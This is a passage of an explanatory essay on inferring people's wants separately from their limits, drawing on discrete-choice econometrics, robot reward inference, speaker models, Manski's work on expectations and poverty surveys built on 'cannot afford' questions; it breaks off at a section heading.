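# Using what people say to tell their wants from their limits

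## Why choices and the state of the world leave wants and limits mixed

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what people want from evidence about them. Economists do it when they estimate demand from purchases, transport planners when they interpret travel surveys, and computer scientists when they build robots that learn a person's aims by watching them or looking round the house. Much of this work starts from behaviour, partly because people can say they want something without having to act on it. But a person may lack something because they never wanted it or because they could not get it, and the lack looks the same either way. Asking people is the obvious remedy, since they can often say which it was, and researchers in several fields have tested how reliable the answers are.

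A *want*, or preference, is the way a person ranks outcomes, whether or not they can obtain them. A *limit*, or constraint, is anything that removes or blocks an option, such as money, law, capacity, skill, health or other people's conduct. A *perceived limit*, which a person only believes exists, can stop them as effectively as a real one. The *choice set* is the set of options open to a person when they choose. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, distinguish it from the *feasible set*, the full list of alternatives from which choice sets are drawn. For example, all the computers on sale in a given year make up a feasible set, while one buyer's choice set holds only those the buyer has heard of and can afford.

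A *revealed preference* is a want that an observer infers from a person's choice, assuming the observer knows what options the person had. A *stated preference* is a want that an observer infers from what a person says, including answers to hypothetical questions. *Identification* means that the data and the stated assumptions together fit only one answer. More data does not guarantee identification, because if two accounts of the world predict exactly the same observations, a larger sample measures those observations more precisely but does not help anyone decide between the accounts.

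### Sixty households without a car

Take an imaginary town of 100 households, of which 60 have no car. Suppose that a household owns a car whenever it both wants one and is able to have one. Suppose also that wanting and being able are independent, so that the households able to have a car are no keener on cars than the others. Then

P(owns a car) = P(wants one) × P(able to have one) = 0.4

and many pairs of numbers satisfy the equation. Perhaps everybody wants a car and four in ten can have one (1.0 × 0.4), or everybody could have one and four in ten want it (0.4 × 1.0), or eight in ten want one and half are able (0.8 × 0.5). The households fall into four cells, which each account fills differently.

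| Households | 1.0 × 0.4 | 0.4 × 1.0 | 0.8 × 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want a car and are able (own one) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Want a car and are not able | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Do not want a car and are able | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| Do not want a car and are not able | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An observer in the street can tell the top row from the other three, but can't tell those three apart. But if every limit disappeared and wants stayed the same, ownership would rise to 100 households in the first town, stay at 40 in the second and rise to 80 in the third.

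Independence is also a generous assumption, because income probably affects both whether a household can pay for a car and what kind of life it has in mind. Without independence, any division of the 60 households among the three lower cells fits the observation. Since a household can always go without a car, the 40 owners show only that at least 40 households wanted one and at least 40 could have one.

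Real households without cars divide in a similar way. Brown (2017), in *Car-less or car-free?*, separates those that have no car by choice (car-free) from those that have none because of a constraint (car-less), and argues that the difference matters to cities deciding where to invest. The two labels don't quite fit the three cells, because a household that neither wants a car nor could have one might truthfully give either reason for not owning one.

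Ribeiro (2026), in *Choice and welfare under social constraints*, studies groups whose members choose under a social constraint that the observer knows only imperfectly. Differing choices, along with more information about the constraint, help the observer recover the members' preferences, while uniform choices make this harder. The car example has a similar problem in the extreme case. If none of the 100 households owned a car, there would no longer be a floor of 40, and an observer could not tell whether the households were unable to get cars or did not want them.

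### The formula for more than two options

Most choices offer more than a yes or a no, and the choice sets behind them vary from person to person. The general expression for the share of people who choose option j is

P(j) = Σ P(j chosen from O) × P(O)

where the sum runs over every possible choice set O. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, trace this way of handling unknown choice sets to work by the economist Charles Manski in 1977. The first factor reflects wants, given what is on offer. The second reflects limits. In the car example only two choice sets exist, one with a car in it and one without. Nobody can choose a car from the second, so the sum shrinks to the product used above.

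How much a choice reveals about preferences depends on the set of options the person chose from. Barseghyan and colleagues explain that a choice from everything feasible shows that the person prefers that option to all the others, while a choice from a set of one reveals nothing about preferences. Researchers often do not know which options a person was choosing from. Sometimes nobody recorded the set, as when a study of college enrolment lacks the list of colleges that admitted each student. In other cases the set exists only in the person's mind, because it depends on which options they noticed or thought worth considering.

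Researchers usually assume that everyone could choose from everything on the market, which is convenient but often wrong. Crawford and colleagues show that, in a standard statistical model of choice, including options a person did not have makes the estimates of preference inconsistent, meaning that they stay wrong however large the sample grows. One remedy they survey uses a person's other choices as evidence of what was within reach. A household that owned a car two years ago could evidently have one then, and can probably have one now if its circumstances have not changed. That condition is an assumption about limits, and the purchase record does not test it. They also mention that researchers can ask people which alternatives they considered. This approach uses what people say to learn about the choice set, but still infers their wants from their behaviour.

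Researchers can assume much less, but the answer is then less precise. Barseghyan and colleagues assume only that each choice set has some known minimum size. If a household had at least three of five options, its choice must be among its own top three, because at most two better ones can have been missing. This reasoning gives a range of preferences that fit the data. They applied it to car insurance deductibles, the part of a collision loss that the household pays itself. The choices were compatible with quite low risk aversion, although earlier studies had reported levels that seemed implausibly high. More than three in four households made choices that could be explained only if some options were unavailable to them. Some of what had looked like strong risk aversion may therefore have reflected limited options, either because insurers quoted only some of the deductibles or because tight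 budgets ruled others out.

This method doesn't help with the car example. There are only two options, so a minimum of two would mean assuming that every household can have a car, which is the point in question.

### Two sources of variation

Agarwal and Somaini (2025), in *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints*, describe fairly exactly what would separate wants from limits. In their model, each person attaches a value to each option, and a variable y raises or lowers that value without affecting whether the option is available. A second variable, z, removes the option from the person's choice set once it passes a threshold, but has no effect on how much the person wants the option. The person then takes the most valued available option, or none. Neither the values nor the thresholds appear in the data, and both may depend on the same hidden traits of the person.

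In the simplest case, there is only one option. A small change in y alters the outcome only for people who could have the option and were almost indifferent about taking it. A small change in z alters the outcome only for people who wanted the option and were close to losing access to it. By varying both and recording who switches, a researcher can build up the joint distribution of wants and limits within the range over which y and z vary.

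Suppose a lender in the imaginary town changes its rules so that ten households that could not have had a car now can, whether or not they want one. If everybody in the town wants a car, all ten buy. In the 0.8 × 0.5 town, where 80% of households want a car, about eight buy. If every household could already get a car, the new rules have no effect. A new tram stop, by contrast, makes a car less worth having without changing who can get one. Each of these variables helps separate wants from limits only if it affects just one of them. If the lender announced its new rules with an advertising campaign that made cars more attractive, the number of new buyers would again reflect both.

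Agarwal and Somaini also prove that both variables are necessary unless the researcher adds other restrictions. Without variation in z, wants remain undetermined even if the researcher can observe the effect of y over its whole range. They show this by constructing a second combination of wants and choice sets that produces exactly the same market shares. On their account, restrictions can stand in for the missing variation, for instance by specifying how choice sets form or limiting how tastes can differ between people. The central difficulty in learning wants from choices alone is that the answer comes partly from the assumptions unless the evidence includes something that changes limits without changing wants.

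They applied the method to kidney dialysis in California, using patients who began treatment between 2015 and 2018 at one of about 550 facilities. The variable that shifts wants was distance, which matters a great deal to dialysis patients because they typically spend several hours at a facility up to three times a week. The variable that shifts limits was excess occupancy, the number of patients at a facility on the day a new patient starts minus an estimate of the facility's normal load. For each patient above normal, the time until the facility took its next new patient grew by about 1.6%. Patients also travelled further when the facilities near home were unusually full.

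Agarwal and Somaini estimate a 59.1% chance that a patient's first-choice facility would accept that patient. The data show where each patient started treatment but not who was refused, so the estimate depends on the model and on the statistical distributions Agarwal and Somaini chose. They chose those distributions to make the estimation feasible, because even fourteen facilities, roughly the number within ten miles of a patient, allow 16,384 different choice sets. The estimate also depends on their claim that short-term crowding does not itself put patients off. In support, they report that a facility's excess occupancy in one year has almost no correlation with its excess occupancy in the next (0.06), so a patient would have little reason to judge a facility by how full it was that day. This seems reasonable, although some patients might still have left on seeing a crowded waiting room.

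When Agarwal and Somaini re-estimated demand as if every patient could go anywhere, the estimates mistook limits for wants in several places. The baseline value of a facility belonging to a chain, expressed in miles of travel, fell from 5.3 to 2.4. Patients who had ended up outside the facilities in the sample appeared to value those facilities less. Tastes also appeared to differ more between patients than in the full model. In both models, facilities with a bigger market share had a higher estimated value, but the relationship was steeper in the model that ignored rationing. These results are milder than Agarwal and Somaini's summary, which says that ignoring rationing would make the largest facilities look the most desirable.

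A cruder correction, which added excess occupancy to the patients' wants, did not solve the problem. In the full model, the facilities were turning patients away, but the cruder correction produced a negative estimate for occupancy, which on its own would lead a reader to conclude that patients dislike busy facilities.

### Inferring wants from the state of the world

The same difficulty is harder to resolve when an observer never sees people choose and sees only the surroundings they have left behind. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) proposes using those surroundings as evidence about wants, because a robot usually begins work in a place that people have been using for some time and have arranged to suit themselves. If a room in daily use contains an unbroken vase, the occupants have probably been careful with it, and the robot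 can learn to go around the vase even though nobody mentioned it.

Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, works backwards from a single snapshot. It represents the wants of a person, Alice, as a reward function, a rule that scores each state of the world by a set of weights θ. For any candidate θ it computes how probable the observed state s₀ would be:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

The sum runs over every history τ of a given length that ends in s₀. The probability of each history is made up of two kinds of factor. One is the chance that a person with wants θ takes each action, assuming people usually, but not always, pick actions that serve their wants. The other is the chance that the world responds to each action as it does in that history. The algorithm searches for the θ that makes the snapshot most probable. The formula resembles the choice-set formula in having one part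 for wants and another for what the world permits.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated grids. In the first, a vase stood in the middle of the room, where Alice could easily have knocked it over on the way to her goal. If she had not cared about vases, she would probably have broken it. Because it was intact, the algorithm gave broken vases a negative weight, and the robot went around it. In another grid, the vase stood far from any sensible route for Alice, so it would have stayed intact whether or not she cared about it. The algorithm gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot, whose own route passed the vase, walked straight over it. The weight was reasonable, because the snapshot held no evidence either way, but the robot treated the lack of evidence as a sign that Alice did not care. When the researchers made the robot unsure where Alice had started,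 it considered histories in which she might have hit the vase, and it avoided the vase again.

In the battery test, a toy train ran on batteries that nobody could replace. Two batteries had been in the room at the start, and one remained while the train was still running. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and that she did not want batteries. The second inference is odd, but Shah and colleagues explain that the two wants are nearly indistinguishable in this setting, since either would account for a battery having gone into the train. The robot still helped by delivering the last battery, so good behaviour in the test did not require a correct account of what Alice wanted.

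All of this relies on knowledge that the designers supplied, namely the features that a reward could depend on and the environment's dynamics, which fully describe what each action can bring about. Shah and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic but necessary when there is only one snapshot to go on, because without the dynamics it is hard to tell whether people brought about a feature of the world or found it there. They give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but did not put there, so their method would not infer that people want it.

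Limits also enter through the dynamics, and an error there makes the algorithm mistake a limit for a want. Suppose the designers' description lets Alice reach every branch of an apple tree when in fact she can reach only the lowest. According to the description, she could have picked the apples still hanging on the upper branches, so the algorithm lowers its estimate of how much she likes apples. One experiment introduced a similar error by giving the algorithm a wrong figure for how long Alice had been acting. When the figure was too high, the algorithm got worse at inferring that she wanted apples at all, because having only two in the basket after so long suggested little interest, when in fact she had been short of time. Its inferences about what to avoid suffered less, since a vase that stays intact for longer is, if anything, stronger evidence of care.

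Later work made the link with choice sets explicit. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of the world as an implicit choice by the people in it. For example, a robot that sees an untrodden carpet might infer that people avoid it on purpose, but they may just as well have had no way to reach it. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) define the choice set here as the states that people could have reached in the time available, and ask what happens when the robot has the set wrong. Their opening example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper one on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

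To measure the harm from a robot misjudging which options a person has, they simulated people and robots in four grids, with choice sets drawn at random. In most runs the mistake did not change what the robot did, but some cases were much worse than the average. The worst arose when the person's best option was out of their reach but in the robot's assumed set, and each set also held options that the other lacked. At the extreme, the person chose the option they ranked lowest of all those on the robot's list, and the robot concluded that it was their favorite. Because the grids are toy worlds, the frequency of such cases in them is weak evidence of how often they occur among real people. But the same mistake can happen outside the grids. If a household wants a car but has to take the bus, an observer who thinks it could have had a car will wrongly infer that it prefers the bus.

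The robot may not find out that it has assumed the wrong choice set. If a person does something the robot believed impossible, the robot has proof that it was wrong, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that it should then fall back on a safe default. But if the assumed set is too large, it contains everything the person does, so the robot gets no such warning.

People may also pass up something they want because they wrongly think they can't have it, which makes their wants harder to infer from their choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a model that infers a person's wants, beliefs and biases together from a series of actions. When the person may hold false beliefs, a few actions often fit several different sets of wants. Volunteers who interpreted the same actions recognised this ambiguity and offered a range of explanations.

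Shah and colleagues recognised that the inferred reward would often conflict with instructions, because it tends to favour keeping things as they are and people mostly give instructions when they want something changed. In their experiments, they added the inferred reward to the one from the instructions, with a weight to balance them. One of their suggestions for future work is to have the robot tell Alice about the conflict and ask her for more information. In the carless town, this would help a household that says it wants a car, because its request conflicts with what its empty driveway seemed to show. But if a household had long since given up asking for one, there would be no conflict, so the robot would have no reason to ask.

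## How a statement changes the inference, and what must be assumed about the speaker

Suppose an interviewer visits the 60 households in the imaginary town that have no car and asks each one why. Assume for simplicity that every household has exactly one reason. A *limited* household wants a car but cannot have one, and an *unwilling* household could have one but does not want it. Some households answer that they cannot afford a car.

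That answer helps only if one kind of household is more likely to give it than the other. If "we cannot afford it" were simply the polite thing to tell an interviewer, and households of both kinds said it equally often, the interviewer would learn nothing from hearing it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

P(limited | says it) = P(says it | limited) × P(limited) / P(says it)

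The same rule is easier to read as odds:

odds of limited after the answer = odds before × P(says it | limited) / P(says it | unwilling)

When the two probabilities in the last fraction are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. These probabilities form a *speaker model*, an assumption about how likely a person is to say each thing, given their true wants and limits.

### Twenty-seven answers

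Suppose limited households say "we cannot afford it" 80% of the time, and the rest of the time embarrassment leads them to say something else. Unwilling households say it 10% of the time, perhaps because it is easier than defending their tastes. If 27 of the 60 households say it, or 45%, the limited share p has to satisfy

0.45 = 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.5, or 30 households. Of the 27 that said they could not afford a car, 24 are limited and three are not, so a household that says it is limited with probability 0.89. Six of the other 33 are limited too. Taking every answer at face value would have produced a total of 27, which is nearly right, but only because most of the errors cancel out.

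If limited households admit it only half the time, the same 27 answers imply about 52 limited households.

| Limited households say it | Unwilling households say it | Limited households implied | Chance that a household saying it is limited | Chance that any other household is limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 30 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 10% | about 52 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 30% | 18 | 0.53 | 0.11 |

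The last column changes most. Under the first speaker model, a household that gives some other answer, such as "we don't want one", probably doesn't want a car. Under the second, four in five of those households do want one.

Writing a for the share of limited households that say it, b for the share of unwilling ones and s for the share of all households, the general solution is

p = (s − b) / (a − b)

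The closer a and b are, the more a small difference in the answers changes the estimate. If b = 0.1, one more household making the statement raises the estimate by 1.4 households when a = 0.8 and by ten when a = 0.2.

If the interviewer knows nothing about a and b, the 27 answers fit any number of limited households from 0 to 60. Perhaps all 60 are limited and 45% of them admit it, or none are and 45% of them make an excuse. As when ownership was the only evidence, there is one equation and too many unknowns, but the ambiguity is now in the speaker model. Using the answers can still be worthwhile, because even a weak assumption about speakers narrows the range. For example, if no unwilling household claims poverty, at least 27 households are limited. Researchers can also study how people answer questions without studying cars.

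### Statements as choices

A speaker model does not have to be a pair of guessed percentages. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan propose that robots interpret many kinds of human signal as choices, among them demonstrations, spoken instructions and pressing the off switch. The robot has to work out which signals the person could have given and what each would have meant for its own behaviour. It then assumes that a person is more likely to give a signal the better they would like the result:

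P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

Here C is the set of signals the person could have given, c is the one they gave, and r(c) measures how much they would like the behaviour that c leads to. The sum runs over every signal c′ in C. The number β describes how reliably people pick the best signal. At β = 0 they pick at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best.

The signals a person did not give matter especially for language. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still. But someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so, so the robot can infer that they want it to move. Linguists call this *pragmatic reasoning*, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan note that their treatment of language is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of how listeners do it. They also discuss praise and punishment, which experiments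 have shown depend on how well a robot did compared with what the person expected, so a robot that treated praise as a fixed score would misread it.

These signals are mostly instructions or feedback, and a household explaining why it has no car is giving neither. But the formula is easy to adapt by giving the household two possible answers, with a score of 1 for the true reason and 0 for the false one. Setting β to about 1.4 makes limited households say "we cannot afford it" 80% of the time, as before. It also makes unwilling households say it 20% of the time, because in this model both kinds make mistakes equally often. The 27 answers then imply 25 limited households instead of 30. Embarrassment, however, pushes answers in one direction. To represent it, a modeller would have to include the discomfort of each answer in its score, and would need some evidence of how large that discomfort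 is.

A robot can be wrong about what a person could have said, as well as about what they could have done. Suppose a form asks why a household has no car and offers only "cannot afford it" and "do not want it", but nobody in the household can see well enough to drive. Either answer will be partly wrong, and an analyst who forgets that these were the only options will take the answer too literally.

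Several signals can be combined by multiplying their probabilities, provided each depends only on the person's wants and not on the other signals. In the first speaker model, a limited household is eight times as likely as an unwilling one to say it cannot afford a car. If the answers are independent, a limited household is 64 times as likely to say so on two occasions. A household that was equally likely to be limited or unwilling beforehand is then about 98% likely to be limited. But people who have given an excuse once tend to repeat it, so a repeated excuse should add little or no evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan caution more generally that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse goal than a designer could have written by hand.

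### Speech is also behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observation alone is not enough to reveal the speaker model, even with a preference for simple explanations. An observer could follow a household for years, hear everything its members said and see everything they did, and still be unable to determine from this how their words relate to their wants.

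Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the wants in the reward function into actions. The planner includes the person's biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The observer sees only the *policy*, a complete rule for what the person does in each situation. They make the observer's task easier by assuming perfect knowledge of both the policy and the environment, so outside limits such as prices or laws pose no problem. Only the limits inside the person are still mixed up with wants.

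A planner and a reward function explain the person if

planner(reward) = policy

For any policy and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation. One such planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward. So a household that has never looked at a car could, with a suitable planner, want a car more than anything else. An observer who acts on a guess about the reward also has no guarantee of doing tolerably well. Whatever the observer does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes that course of action at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

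Scientists often choose among explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the explanation. They then construct three absurd explanations that fit any person:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces their behaviour regardless.
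- The person wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing.
- The person wants the opposite of what they are doing, and always picks the worst action available.

A programmer who has a description of the behaviour can write any of these absurd explanations with a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because running its planner on its reward reproduces the behaviour. The absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest. Flipping both the person's wants in a sensible explanation and the way its planner pursues them also gives the same behaviour, with a program of nearly the same length.

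Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation is considerably longer because it has to record the size of every bias. They mention an experiment in which irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their proof depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, because the true explanation could have the shortest program in a contrived language.

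The reversed explanation has a counterpart in the interviews. Suppose limited households say "we cannot afford it" 10% of the time and unwilling ones say it 80% of the time. Twenty-seven such answers again imply 30 limited households, but now a household that says it cannot afford a car has only an 11% chance of being limited. The count of answers does not rule this out, though few people would believe that most households in a town say the reverse of what they mean.

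Recording more conversation would not help either. A policy covers all of a person's actions, including speech, so the theorem applies to words as much as to purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider relying on people's judgements of their own rationality, but object that these vary with culture, personal history, and even the order of the questions.

The theorem is a strong objection to claiming that statements, or any other behaviour, can settle what people want without further assumptions, but a weaker objection to using statements at all. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people routinely judge each other's wants and lapses, and often agree. They conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that people cannot have got these from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions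 would let an observer infer the rest from data. One might be that people usually try to say what is true. This would rule out the town of reversed answers, but it would not help the observer choose between 80% and 50%.

### Mental models and outside checks

Armstrong has since proposed grounding preferences in people's mental models instead of their behaviour. The basic unit is a comparison someone makes in their head between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. Two people could behave identically while making different comparisons, so a theorem about behaviour does not apply. He accepts that treating these comparisons as preferences is itself a normative assumption, which a designer has to choose.

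The proposal helps separate wants from limits. Someone who compares life with a car to life without one, keeping everything else the same, leaves out the price and the driving test, so the comparison is only about the want. The obvious way to learn about it is to ask the person and treat the answer as evidence of what is in their head. Armstrong recommends asking carefully, because a question can create a new preference, and a questioner with an interest in the answer could steer it. He prefers short hypothetical questions that disturb the person's state of mind as little as possible, and would give less weight to answers about extreme situations.

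But an observer who has only the answer must still make an assumption about how well it reflects the mental model. Reading the comparison directly from the brain would avoid this assumption, but no one yet knows how to do that in enough detail. For now, Armstrong's proposal clarifies what a statement is evidence for but does not supply the percentages.

Outside checks can supply some of these figures. Suppose a lender's files in the next town identify 20 households that were eager to buy a car but were refused a loan and had no other way to pay. An interviewer asks why they have no car, and 16 of the 20 say they cannot afford one. That supports the 80% figure, but the sample is small. The usual margin of two standard errors runs from about 62% to 98%, which implies between 24 and 40 limited households in the original town, if the 10% figure for unwilling households is right.

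The two groups may also talk differently, since households that have already discussed their finances with a lender may be franker than those that never applied. The check also requires everyone to accept a refused loan as proof of a limit. Under Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, that is another assumption, but it is much easier to defend than a guess about embarrassment.

### Asking what people believe

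For a long time, economists were more suspicious of statements than other social scientists were, partly because of how they defined preference. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that older theories of utility start with a preference and derive the choice from it, while revealed preference theory starts with the choice. Under the revealed preference definition, a preference ordering is only a formal description of what somebody chooses, so there is no separate want for a statement to report.

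The economist Amartya Sen questioned this approach in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), which defenders of using statements as evidence often cite. According to *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Sen argued that revealed preference theory always relied on mental states. Choices can reveal a person's ranking only if the person has one. Whether the choices do express that ranking is then an empirical question, since people sometimes act strategically and may even want to hide their preferences.

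This weakens the usual case for trusting actions and ignoring what people say. People can give false reasons, but they can also mislead by what they do. A family might go everywhere by bicycle to impress the neighbours while privately wanting a car. Actions are often harder to fake than words, which is a good reason to give them more weight in many cases, but not to ignore words altogether.

In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) makes a parallel argument about beliefs. When people are unsure what will happen, their choices depend on both what they want and what they expect, so different combinations of the two can lead to the same choice. Economists usually deal with this problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct. Manski finds this implausible, partly because experts themselves disagree about matters such as how much schooling raises earnings. He proposes asking people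 what they expect instead.

His example is the *ultimatum game*, in which one player, the proposer, offers to share a sum of money with another. If the other player accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half. Experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness, but a selfish proposer who fears a refusal may also offer half. The possibility of refusal is a limit set by the other player's conduct, and the proposer's expectation of it is a perceived limit.

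Manski considers proposers with two kinds of want and three kinds of expectation. Some care only about their own payoff. Others care about fairness, and in his model they maximise the product of the two payoffs. With $100 to divide, they would make these offers:

| What the proposer expects | Selfish proposer offers | Fair proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for $50 | $25 | $50 |
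| Chance of acceptance rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Chance of acceptance rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six types offer an even split, so that offer alone does not show whether a proposer is fair. Suppose the experimenter also asks proposers what they expect, and they answer truthfully. A proposer who offers $50 and has the first expectation must be fair, since a selfish one would have offered $25, while anyone who offers $50 with the third expectation must be selfish. With the second expectation, fair and selfish proposers both offer $50, so the experimenter would need other evidence to tell them apart. Asking people about a perceived limit can therefore sometimes reveal what they want without asking about the want itself.

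Manski reports a similar risk in studies of education. Suppose young people ignore their own ability when they estimate how much schooling will raise their earnings. A researcher who assumes they take ability into account may conclude from their choices that they don't care about the earnings at all.

Economists have often said that one should believe only what people do. Manski looked for the scientific basis of their hostility to asking people about their expectations and found little. He mentions a 1946 critique of interviews with businessmen, and some disappointing attempts in the 1950s and early 1960s to predict purchases from what households said about their financial prospects. He argues that the profession drew a much broader conclusion from these than the evidence supported.

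In 1966 the economist Thomas Juster suggested that people say they intend to buy something when they think the purchase is likely enough for "yes" to be a better answer than "no". This is a speaker model with a threshold, and it explains why yes-or-no answers carry so little information. A household with a 45% chance of buying a car and one with a 5% chance might both say no. Juster instead offered people eleven levels of likelihood, from almost no chance (1 in 100) to practically certain (99 in 100). Their answers predicted what they later bought better than yes-or-no intentions did.

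Numbers also help because phrases such as "fairly likely" mean different things to different people. Manski and others found that survey respondents answered questions about probabilities as readily as verbal ones. They used the whole scale, usually rounding to the nearest 5%, although some researchers had doubted that they would cope with probabilities or had expected them to answer only 0, 50 or 100%.

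Manski mostly assumes that people's answers faithfully describe their beliefs, which is itself a model of the speaker. Researchers can compare stated probabilities with how often the events occur, but a mismatch could mean either that respondents reported their beliefs badly or that they accurately reported mistaken beliefs. Researchers trying to explain a choice need to know what the person believed, even if the belief was mistaken.

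### Asking what people could have chosen

A statement can also be about the choice set. Such statements are particularly useful to transport researchers, because travel records often show that somebody took the bus but not whether they could have driven. The formula in the previous section handled unknown choice sets by summing the probabilities over all of them. Ben-Akiva and Boccara's 1995 model of *latent* choice sets, those the researcher cannot see, gives each set a probability based on constraints that may or may not apply to a person.

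Bierlaire, Hurtubia and Flötteröd (2009), in *An experimental analysis of the implicit choice set generation*, set out how this works. Each option i has a probability φᵢ of being available, which may depend on features such as the length of the journey. If availability of one option is independent of the others, then

P(O) = Π φᵢ × Π (1 − φⱼ) / [1 − Π (1 − φₖ)]

The first product covers the options in the choice set O and the second covers those outside it. The denominator, whose product covers every option, removes the case in which the person has no option at all. Suppose a traveller can always take the bus and has a car available half the time. There are two possible choice sets, each with probability 0.5. If the traveller likes the bus and the car equally, the chance of taking the bus is

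0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The full model becomes unwieldy with many options, so some researchers use a shortcut that makes an option less attractive if it may be unavailable. In the bus example, this gives a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.75. Bierlaire and colleagues tested the shortcut on simulated choices based on 5,607 observations from a Swiss travel survey. They made cars less likely to be available on longer journeys, with a 50% chance at three hours. When availability fell off gradually, the full model recovered the three-hour figure almost exactly, while the shortcut gave an estimate of about 2.2 hours. The shortcut also underestimated how much travellers disliked cost and travel time. It treats a limit as a weaker want, which a sufficiently attractive option can overcome, but a person with no car cannot drive one however much they want to.

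Estimating such models from behaviour alone is often difficult. Ben-Akiva and colleagues, describing a broader family of models, recommend adding survey answers as further evidence of what the behaviour leaves hidden. If m is a person's answer to a question about which options they had, it enters the choice-set formula as one more factor:

P(j and m) = Σ P(j chosen from O) × P(m | O) × P(O)

If people always described their options correctly, only the choice sets that match the answer would remain in the sum. If their answers had nothing to do with their options, the new factor would be the same for every O, and the analyst would learn nothing from the answer. Most real answers presumably fall somewhere in between. The formula also assumes that the answer depends only on the options, not on the choice. Someone who took the bus might falsely say there was no car, because that makes the decision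 easier to justify.

"Was there a car you could have used this morning?" has an advantage over a question about wants, because someone else can sometimes check the answer. A researcher could compare it with a vehicle register or ask another member of the household. Checked answers from part of a sample can then help researchers estimate the speaker model for everyone else.

The answer may still be ambiguous, because people can choose only from options they know about. A traveller who has never heard of a bus route will say that there was no bus, even if one was running. That answer accurately describes the options the traveller considered, so it is enough to explain today's choice. But somebody deciding whether to add buses or print timetables would need to know whether there was no bus or the traveller hadn't heard of it.

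Researchers can sometimes tell wants from limits without asking people. Aguiar and Kashaev (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, recover both preferences and choice sets from repeated choices, if there are relatively few possible choice sets or enough repetitions. Commuters who decide every morning how to travel could supply such data, but a household that has never owned a car supplies very little, even if it is observed for many years.

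## Asking for the reason: "cannot afford it" or "do not want it"

Interviewers already ask thousands of real households much the same question. In a typical poverty survey, respondents say which things they have from a list of things most people consider basic, such as a warm coat or a yearly holiday. For anything they lack, they say whether they cannot afford it or have some other reason. Going without something because one cannot afford it is called an *enforced lack*. Researchers who use the question usually count only enforced lacks as signs of poverty, so the unwilling households in the imaginary town would be left out of the count because of their own answers.

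### From cooked breakfasts to enforced lack

The sociologist Peter Townsend's large 1979 study of poverty in Britain scored people on an index of deprivation, and going without a cooked breakfast raised the score. As Dunn and Saunders recount in *The Rise of Mass Poverty*, David Piachaud objected in 1981 that some people might skip a cooked breakfast by choice. Townsend had recorded only whether people had each thing, so he could not tell whether those who went without could not afford it or did not want it.

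Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley added the missing question in a 1983 survey, reported in their 1985 book *Poor Britain*. They first asked people which of 35 items were necessary, meaning that every adult should be able to afford them and nobody should have to go without. An item counted as a necessity if more than half of respondents called it necessary. Respondents then said which items they had, and sorted the rest into "don't have and don't want" and "don't have and can't afford".

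Mack and Lansley defined poverty as "an enforced lack of socially perceived necessities" and counted people as poor if they lacked three or more. Halleröd (1994), in *A New Approach to the Direct Consensual Measurement of Poverty*, reports that they chose three because people at every income level often lacked one or two necessities, while those lacking three or more tended to have low incomes and other troubles. Halleröd considers the choice reasonable but arbitrary, since Mack and Lansley offered no theory that favoured three over two or four.

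Researchers repeated the survey in 1990, 1999 and 2012. By the three-item rule, poverty rose from 14% in 1983 to 24% in 1999. For 2012, Dunn and Saunders quote 30% from a later book by Lansley and Mack, while Mack gives 33% in *Consensual method*. Dunn and Saunders argue that changes to the list produced the increase. The adult necessities that researchers dropped had an average enforced lack of 2.8% in their last survey, and the ones they added started at 9.5%. When Dunn and Saunders kept only the items that appeared in the 1983, 1999 and 2012 surveys, plus newly invented ones, the poverty rate fell by more than half. So even if everybody answers truthfully, the number of people with enforced lacks depends heavily on which items the interviewer asks about.

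The answer "don't want" can also go out of date. In 1999, 56% of respondents said they did not have internet access and did not want it. By 2012 the figure was 9%. Most of the earlier answers were probably honest, since there was less to do online and fewer people to do it with. But a planner who treated those answers as permanent would have badly underestimated how many people would want a connection by 2012.

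### One budget, several lacks

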